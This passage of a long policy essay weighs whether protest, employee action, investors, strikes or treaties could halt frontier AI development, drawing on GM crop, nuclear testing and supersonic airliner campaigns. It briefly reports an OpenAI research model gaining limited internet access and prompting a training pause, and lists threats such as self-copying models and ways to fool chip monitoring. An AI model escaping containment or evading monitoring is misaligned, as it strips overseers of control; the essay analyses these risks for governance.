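| Trigger events | Mad cow disease, Dolly the cloned sheep | None yet | September's warnings from AI staff |
| Industry lobbying | $5 million on one Monsanto advertising campaign | Probably less than biotech's | Much richer companies |
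| Pressure through customers | Shops could switch cheaply | Unlikely to stop development | Businesses use AI far more |
| Places acting alone | National bans pushed EU rules upwards | Companies would simply move | State pauses on buildings, not training |

In 2023 Harrison thought the lack of political allies outweighed every reason for optimism. That obstacle has shrunk a little. Pressure through customers, which was so important in the GM case, looks less promising.

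Harrison gave three reasons to doubt that campaigns aimed at AI companies' customers could stop development. The companies weren't trying to make money soon, AI was in too many products to boycott, and people used much of it for free. The first reason is weaker now. *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, so they have far more business to lose.

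Most of their customers have no equivalent of non-GM soya, though. If the supermarket above saved £15 per customer by using AI, giving it up would make sense only if it expected half its customers to leave otherwise. It could change supplier cheaply, but that would only move money from one developer to another. Insurers are a possible exception. GMWatch reported that insurers would not cover British GM farmers in 2003, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from company policies. Businesses bearing those risks themselves might use AI more cautiously, though they would probably still use it.

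AI campaigners do have one advantage that GM campaigners lacked, which is sympathisers inside the companies. Harrison worried that disruptive protests could alienate them.

### Google and Project Maven

Outside hostility can change the balance of power inside a company. *From Streets to Suites*, by Weber, Rao and Thomas, covers six German drug companies between 1980 and 1990, when campaigners in Germany were attacking genetic engineering. The campaign weakened the managers who championed biotechnology, divided the leadership and made returns look less certain. Some of the companies then shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. Weber told Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* that "It was not about caving in or winning," and none of the companies consciously gave in.

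At Google, employees led the protest. In March 2018 journalists revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June managers said they would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

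Google gave up little. The contract was reportedly worth no more than $15 million at first, although internal emails show that staff expected later work to bring in far more, and Google said that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. AI engineers were scarce and could easily find another job.

The concession lasted less than seven years. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it deleted the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and that December the Pentagon put Google's Gemini model on its internal AI platform. Meanwhile, the Maven programme had continued with other contractors, chiefly Palantir. During the 2026 war on Iran, Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed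 by AI* (2026).

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives Maven as an example of a successful employee protest. Across the 43 AI disputes it examines, success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented cases, so the collection can't show how often such protests win. They also list ways organisations respond, including denying harm, avoiding scrutiny and making a strategic concession to gain time. In hindsight, Google's 2018 principles look like such a concession, although the managers who wrote them may have meant them.

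### Staff at the AI companies

The largest revolt at an AI company aimed to keep the company running as before. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Researchers at a frontier company clearly have power when nearly all of them act together. But many of them would have lost a fortune in shares if OpenAI had collapsed in 2023, and staff who own shares today have even more to lose from a halt.

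Departures can also create new developers. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. They did not threaten to stop work. They addressed the government, whereas the Maven signatories had told their own chief executive to drop a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ well over ten thousand people, so the letter's signatories were a minority.

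Such warnings may matter most as evidence for politicians. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman asking how many more engineers and scientists from the leading companies must speak out before Congress regulates the industry.

### Leaders who say they want to slow down

In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

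If each such step otherwise took developers six months, the wait would make it a third to a half longer. They could use some of the wait for other work, so the real delay would be shorter.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks's complaint is that the leading companies want rules that suit them and burden their competitors. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that startups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California safety law it supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

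That is a good answer about startups, but it doesn't cover rivals of nearly Anthropic's size. On 17 November Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. A compulsory wait for everyone would help preserve that ranking. But the government's power to block training would first affect whichever company was ahead. Altman and Hassabis also had less reason than Amodei to freeze the ranking, and they still backed the September call. However, backing a slower pace in general commits them to much less than backing the plan would.

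Others accuse Anthropic of the opposite fault. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and criticising it for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. They could agree that Anthropic was inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do. Harrison had advised campaigners to accuse executives of this kind of hypocrisy, because abstract talk of risk seldom moves people to act.

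Amodei's position is more consistent than the statement implies. A company that expects rivals to overtake it during a pause has reason both to drop its own promise and to want a law that binds everyone. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way. Musk's record gives grounds for suspicion, because he signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, then launched his own AI company that July.

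Stopping work, at some cost, is better evidence of sincerity, and OpenAI has done it twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. PauseAI had demonstrated in London five days before the September pause, but OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own containment, and protest probably had almost no effect on the decision.

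Scientists have paused research before and then resumed it under rules they helped to write. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most complied. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which Berg organised, about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors agreed on voluntary safety guidelines, and the experiments resumed. Twenty years later, the industry that grew out of this research was selling GM soya to Europe.

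The quarrel between Sacks and the AI executives is still a split among powerful people, of the kind that Kolb found most closely linked to success against nuclear power. But in Kolb's successful cases a major party wanted to end the programme, whereas Amodei and Sacks disagree about how fast to develop AI and who should set the pace. The companies had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, so they are not in open conflict with the administration. A movement could still use the dispute to get a law that lets the government block a training run, and then press the government to use it.

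### Investors

Frontier AI depends heavily on people who could put their money elsewhere. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned spending for the year by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at as much as $740 billion in total. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the boom had left Alphabet and Meta with negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to help fund their spending.

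On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) listed investors' worries as financing, the return on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. Campaigners can claim some credit for the last worry. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

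A falling share price takes no money out of a company, but it makes raising new money more expensive. A developer that raises $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, including the new money, gives up 5% of its shares, compared with 6.7% at a valuation of $750 billion. Its owners would dislike that but could bear it. Monsanto's investors left because shops were refusing the product, whereas sales of AI were still growing fast in 2026. If AI companies show good returns, investors could come back as quickly as they left.

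Persuading investors to sell on principle has a weak record, because somebody else buys the shares. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the campaign to withdraw investment from apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on the value of companies with business there. Lenders did more harm to South Africa's economy. In the summer of 1985, during a wave of unrest, the bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, mainly because it was worried about getting its money back. Other banks followed for the same reason, and within weeks the government had to freeze its debt repayments. Lenders could similarly refuse data centre builders with large debts, but Microsoft and Alphabet earn enough from other products to keep training models without new loans.

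### Strikes

AI companies already depend less on work that their staff could stop by striking. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work.

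If a laboratory needs 1,000 engineers to keep a training programme going, a strike by half of them would slow it badly. If AI lets 100 engineers do the same work, the company could lose 900 and continue, as long as the right 100 stayed. Those 100 would have great power if they acted together, because nobody else could check what the models were doing. But managers could choose them for loyalty and pay them extremely well. A strike by researchers would therefore do the most damage if it came soon. July's signatories have not proposed one.

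Workers in other industries have used strikes to limit automation. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts walked out for three days in October 2024, and their next contract barred fully automated port equipment. They won because ships couldn't unload without them. The ban covers only the ports where they work, and strikes against AI in offices and studios can likewise limit its use only in the strikers' own workplaces.

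Strikes in the supply chain could do more, because every developer needs chips, buildings and electricity. The largest union at Samsung, which makes memory chips, began an indefinite strike over pay in July 2024. Its members returned to work within a month, and the company said production had not suffered. Chip factories are highly automated. Electricians and construction workers would be harder to replace, but many of their unions want data centres built, because the projects bring years of well-paid work.

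## Rival states and the limits of stopping alone

If a movement stopped every American company from training new models, companies in other countries could carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate the problem. Cold War campaigners against weapons and aircraft were also told that the Soviet Union would carry on, and some of them won anyway.

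### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The wind carried radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million Japanese people, about a third of the population, signed petitions against the bomb. Opposition grew in other countries as scientists traced strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, into milk and children's teeth. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. That November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing.

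No treaty bound the Soviet Union and the United States to their pause in nuclear testing, which lasted just under three years. The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, the Americans followed two weeks later, and in October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, gives some of the credit to public fear of fallout and to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met off the record and worked through the technical questions.

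The treaty left underground tests legal, largely because they were hard to verify. A bomb in the atmosphere scatters debris that an aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. To get the treaty through the Senate, Kennedy also promised his generals a vigorous underground testing programme. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground. The treaty reduced the fallout that had frightened people, and the movement shrank while the arms race went on.

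France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until October 1980, so atmospheric testing did not end worldwide until 17 years after the treaty. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests but has never come into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since. That restraint may not last. Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again*, by veterans of the 1980s movement, reported that President Trump ordered American testing to resume in October 2025 and that Vladimir Putin then asked for plans to respond.

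### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the *Washington Post* revealed that the US government was paying for a neutron warhead, which kills mainly through radiation and does less blast damage than other nuclear weapons. The army wanted to deploy it in West Germany, where NATO expected to face more Soviet tanks than it could otherwise stop. Opponents called it a bomb that killed people and spared property.

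The campaign was strongest in the Netherlands, where about 1.2 million people signed a petition. The Dutch defence minister resigned in March 1978 because he opposed the weapon. Dutch communists had started the petition, and Moscow encouraged protests across western Europe. President Carter wanted the allies to ask for the warhead publicly, but none would do so without conditions, and on 7 April 1978 he deferred production.

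The deferral lasted three years and four months. Reagan ordered production in August 1981, and the army stored several hundred of the warheads in the United States until the early 1990s. It never stationed them in Europe. France tested a neutron bomb in 1980, and China tested one in 1988.

The campaign may also have helped to bring worse weapons to Europe. Carter's retreat embarrassed Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, who had defended the warhead against much of his own party. NATO governments wanted to show that they could still agree on something difficult, and in December 1979 they decided to station 572 new American missiles in western Europe. The main reason for the decision was the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, so NATO would quite possibly have made it anyway.

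### The Nuclear Freeze

The new missiles provoked far larger protests in Europe, and Reagan's military build-up led to far larger protests in the United States. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, had proposed the freeze in December 1979. Because it applied equally to the Soviet Union, opponents found it harder to call the campaigners Soviet dupes. Supporters first put it on local ballots in western Massachusetts in 1980, and it won even in districts that voted for Reagan.

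A million people rallied in New York's Central Park in June 1982. Ten states voted on the nuclear freeze that year, and only Arizona rejected it. Sojourners counts more than 18 million votes, 60% of them in favour. *Froze and reversed the arms race*, published on Politics Outdoors by David Meyer, a sociologist who wrote a book on the movement, reports that the freeze also contributed to the Democrats' large gains in Congress that November. Unemployment above 10% probably mattered more.

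The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, after adding a clause that would cancel the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. The resolution was not binding, and three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate blocked the resolution in October. Neither superpower stopped testing, building or deploying nuclear weapons because of it.

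People disagree about whether the movement forced Reagan to negotiate. Writers in Sojourners say it did. In April 1982, as the campaign was spreading, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he told protesters "I'm with you". He had already offered in November 1981, five weeks after some 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn, to cancel the new missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Some of his officials backed that offer because they expected the Soviets to refuse it.

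Moscow did refuse, and the Soviets left the talks when the first missiles arrived in West Germany in November 1983. There was no progress until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty close to the 1981 offer. It eliminated a class of land-based missiles, 2,692 in all, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles. By then the Freeze campaign had lost most of its momentum and was merging with an older peace group.

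Meyer thinks the movement changed Reagan's language and priorities, and that Gorbachev made the agreements possible. Harrison's estimates fit that reading, since Harrison attributes much more of Reagan's shift than of the treaties to protest. Reed adds that the movement reached Moscow directly, through Western scientists and doctors whose ideas Gorbachev's advisers took up. If Reed is right, campaigners deserve some of the credit given to Gorbachev.

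The superpowers later cut their arsenals, and the world total fell from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to under 13,000. But the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

### The American supersonic airliner

In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding the Boeing 2707, an American supersonic airliner. Its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, had first flown on the last day of 1968, and its Anglo-French rival, Concorde, two months later. Supporters of the Boeing warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation. The physicist William Shurcliff had been organising opponents since 1967, mainly over the sonic booms that supersonic aircraft make along the ground beneath them.

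The rivals gained little. The Tu-144 carried passengers on one route for about seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land by any airline, which ruled out Concorde's most obvious routes across the United States. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy Concorde a few months earlier because of its running costs. No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since 2003, though in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the overland ban.

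| Campaign | What stopped | Where and for how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Nuclear tests except underground | Three powers from 1963, everywhere from 1980 | Signed the same treaty, or kept testing for years |
| Neutron bomb | Production, and deployment in Europe | US production for 40 months; Europe never received it | France and China tested their own |
| Nuclear Freeze | Nothing at the time; later a class of missiles | United States and Soviet Union, 1987–2019 | Agreed once Gorbachev was in power |
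| Supersonic airliner | Development of the Boeing 2707 | United States, permanently | Flew aircraft that lost money |

The United States acted alone in two of these cases, and in both it gave up something whose value its own experts doubted. Where the weapons mattered to both sides, it stopped only when the Soviet Union did too, and only in ways each could check. The airliner is the most useful precedent for a movement in a single country, because the flight ban also held back foreign aircraft. The United States could do something similar with AI by restricting chip sales or by closing its market to foreign models trained above some limit. But Concorde was a commercial failure, and a foreign company with the world's best AI would have plenty of customers elsewhere.

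### If only the United States stopped

American companies might try to move their training abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and other governments would be glad to host more. A ban on training in American data centres would not prevent this, but a ban on training by American companies could apply wherever they operate, as American sanctions law already does. The owners could then try to sell the business or move its headquarters, and researchers could take jobs with foreign companies. The chips would be harder to move, because most advanced AI chips are American designs and the government already requires licences to export them, which it could refuse.

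Chinese companies are the larger difficulty. The delay from a unilateral American halt would depend on how far behind they are and how fast they could move without anyone to follow. Suppose some dangerous capability lies a year beyond the American frontier. A Chinese developer six months behind would reach it in 18 months at the American pace, so the halt would delay it by only six months. At half that pace, the developer would need 36 months, and the delay would be two years.

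Chinese AI development could plausibly slow if American development halted. Chinese developers have fewer good chips, and some of them train partly on the output of American models, which would stop improving. In November the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips in data centres outside China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a halt would give China a strong reason to spend more, and some researchers who lost their jobs in California might be willing to help.

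Scher and colleagues think even a joint American and Chinese halt would hold for only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because the next country would catch up.

### Why software is harder to give up

After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, inspectors could account for the uranium. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet and American inspectors counted launchers and monitored the gates of each other's factories. These methods worked because a missile is a large object in one place and takes years to replace.

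A trained model is a file, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that nobody can prove to a rival that they have deleted one. Training already involves putting copies of the model on many chips and saving it at intervals, so a developer could keep a secret copy far more easily than an outside thief could steal one. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty proposal, calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

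Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. Training at the frontier may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which fill a building that satellites can see and draw as much power as a town, while one copy of the model may run on only a few. Governments can therefore detect training much more easily than use, and a halt has to come before a dangerous model exists. Barnett also counts as dangerous any model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one.

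Training itself is also getting easier to hide, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates of this saving that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs *C* operations today, the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, and a treaty bans training above a limit of *L*, the limit stops working after

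log(*C* / *L*) / log(*r*) years.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. Suppose a dangerous model would need 10^27 operations today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until it fits under the ban | Years until it escapes monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

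The starting figure is a guess, since nobody knows what a dangerous model would require. The dates vary widely because they depend on an estimate that specialists can't agree on. An enriched-uranium bomb still needs roughly as much uranium as it did in the 1950s, so arms controllers have never faced a limit that goes out of date like this.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

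| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need much less compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can copy themselves and survive without people |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; chip factories in many more places; training split across small, scattered sites; research that evades restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a world with more powers or a war between them |
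| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, and a mass movement could hope to change those three. Public pressure could reduce the companies' influence or make a government accept inspectors, but it could do nothing about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A movement could therefore still remove the obstacles that look largest today, such as the lack of political will, at a later date, as long as the technical obstacles had not yet arisen.

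The developments also reinforce one another. Smuggled chips matter more as training methods improve, and any country that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips first. Barnett sees no reliable way for governments to know when they have passed a point of no return, so he recommends acting early. He suggests steps that would not stop AI development: governments would track chips, build location checks into new ones, keep the supply chain concentrated in a few places, protect whistleblowers and exchange information with China.

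A movement could ask for these measures now, and companies would lose little from them. But the measures would make poor slogans, and a government could adopt all of them and never use the power to stop development.

Barnett assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running under a halt. That assumption has weakened since he wrote, because Anthropic now reports that Claude leads part of its AI research. If models like Claude can already speed up the building of their successors, a halt that left them running would also have to control what people used them for, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

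### What a worldwide halt would involve

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that shows what campaigners for a worldwide halt are asking governments to do. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council and get other countries to join by offering them security and access to AI, or by using sanctions.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored building. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its top speed, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and roughly two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through purchase records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informers. Existing models would stay in use.

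The agreement would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because otherwise the limit would stop working, as the table above shows. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect verification to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. The research ban seems the part of the agreement least likely to hold for decades, because research on algorithms doesn't require a material like uranium, and interviews would be pointless if AI systems could do the research themselves.

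Countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. If a country raced ahead anyway, the coalition could go beyond sanctions and disrupt its AI development, and Barnett accepts that extreme cases might require military force. The agreement would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for any of this yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. Arms control has usually grown this way. It took 24 years to get from the 1963 test ban, which required no inspectors, to a missile treaty that let each side station resident inspectors outside the other's factories.

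### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has proposed slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after a summit in Washington in September, both confirmed a channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

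Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails". But Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the new chip restrictions came out the same week. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

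Official Chinese warnings have become much stronger. Four days before Trump's remark about guardrails, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that no outlet of such authority had used language this strong about the danger. However, the *Qiushi* essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. Chinese companies are meanwhile pressing ahead, and Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

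The warning still matters because nuclear agreements became possible when the rival powers' interests aligned. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead and rejected it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible in the 1960s, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. By that reasoning, a halt to AI would require leaders in Washington and Beijing to fear the technology more than they fear each other.

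The United States and China aren't yet at the point where they would agree to a halt. A freeze at today's level could also look unfair to both, since China would remain behind in models and chips while the United States gave up the chance to extend its lead. A verified halt before the end of 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, although an AI disaster that frightened both governments could change that quickly. Hatz describes the years just after 1945 as such a moment, when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, but it was over by 1951.

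### Public pressure in China

American and European campaigners can influence their own governments, but China has no comparable movement, and the Communist Party would not permit one. Soviet citizens faced similar restrictions. In June 1982, while Americans were preparing for the Central Park rally, a few people in Moscow set up an independent peace group. The police put its members under house arrest, and in August the authorities sent one of the founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital.

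Movements in one bloc can also weaken their own government's bargaining position. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders hoped that Western protesters would stop NATO's new missiles, which gave them less reason to negotiate. An American movement that demanded a halt whatever China did could have the same effect. The Freeze campaign avoided most of this problem by asking both sides to halt, and PauseAI largely avoids it by demanding an international pause.

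Public anger can change national policy in China. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down district of Ürümqi, people in many cities protested against the country's covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks. But lockdowns disrupted daily life for hundreds of millions of people, were already failing to contain a more infectious variant, and were damaging the economy. AI, by contrast, is popular in China, and the government expects it to produce growth. Large job losses are the most likely cause of protest against it, and the government would probably respond by limiting layoffs.

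Scientists may have more influence. Soviet physicists who met Western colleagues at Pugwash could advise their own leaders without appearing disloyal, and Chinese computer scientists are in a similar position. In Beijing in March 2024, several of them, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western researchers in proposing limits that no AI system should cross. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had just warned about. Public pressure in the West can help such scientists indirectly by making it more believable that the United States would keep its side of a bargain.

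### How much time a movement may have

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the decisive period will be very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) says a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its whole research staff than give up the AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

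Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as AI has historically, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused some 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help. They project this rate forward in several ways, which give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

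The forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the most bullish member gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and under the group's most aggressive model the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%. The group was so surprised in three months that it could be wrong again, in either direction. Its new forecast also relies heavily on estimates about a single company. Other forecasts vary too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and many others remain sceptical.

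If the November forecast is right, most of the methods that worked in the past are too slow. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner needed about four years to stop it. Nine years passed between the Bikini explosion and the test ban, and eight between Forsberg's speech and the missile treaty. The campaign against the neutron bomb took ten months but won only a deferral. Restrictions on new data centres would mostly affect capacity due in 2028, and an American president who wanted a halt could not take office before January 2029.

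A delay would be worth more in these circumstances than it was in the Cold War. The forecast assumes nobody slows down on purpose, so a law requiring outside tests before each larger training run, or an agreement between the leading companies, would push the date back and leave more time to negotiate with China. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards. They also warn that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. If the forecast is several years too early, campaigners will have time for elections and treaties, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model will keep falling in the meantime.

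## What stopping costs, and who pays

Delaying a technology also delays any benefits it would have brought. Economists have estimated the resulting losses for nuclear power in Germany and Japan and for a GM crop in India. Most of the people harmed had taken no part in the protests, and where the harm was extra deaths, nobody could identify which deaths were the extra ones.

### Coal in place of German reactors

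Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the Fukushima accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and compares those estimates with what the plants actually did. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

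Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. European governments often use lower values, which would reduce the total. The published version puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, looked at all 17 reactors closed since 2011 and also found extra emissions, illness and deaths.

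But Germany avoided some risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues counted that benefit and found it much smaller than the cost, and a rough check supports them. The world's commercial reactors have had two disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in somewhat under 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 10,000. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion. At that rate, the expected cost of accidents from running 17 reactors is roughly $0.3 billion a year. An accident in crowded Germany would have to be about ten times as expensive as Fukushima for the expected cost to reach even the bottom of the published range.

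The comparison is a more serious problem. The 2000 agreement would have closed the reactors anyway, most of them by the early 2020s, so the study measures the cost of giving up nuclear power, not of Angela Merkel's decision in 2011. Protest was also only part of the cause of the exit. If it added 10 to 30 percentage points to its chance, as Harrison estimated, protest's expected share of the cost is between €0.3 billion and €2.4 billion a year.

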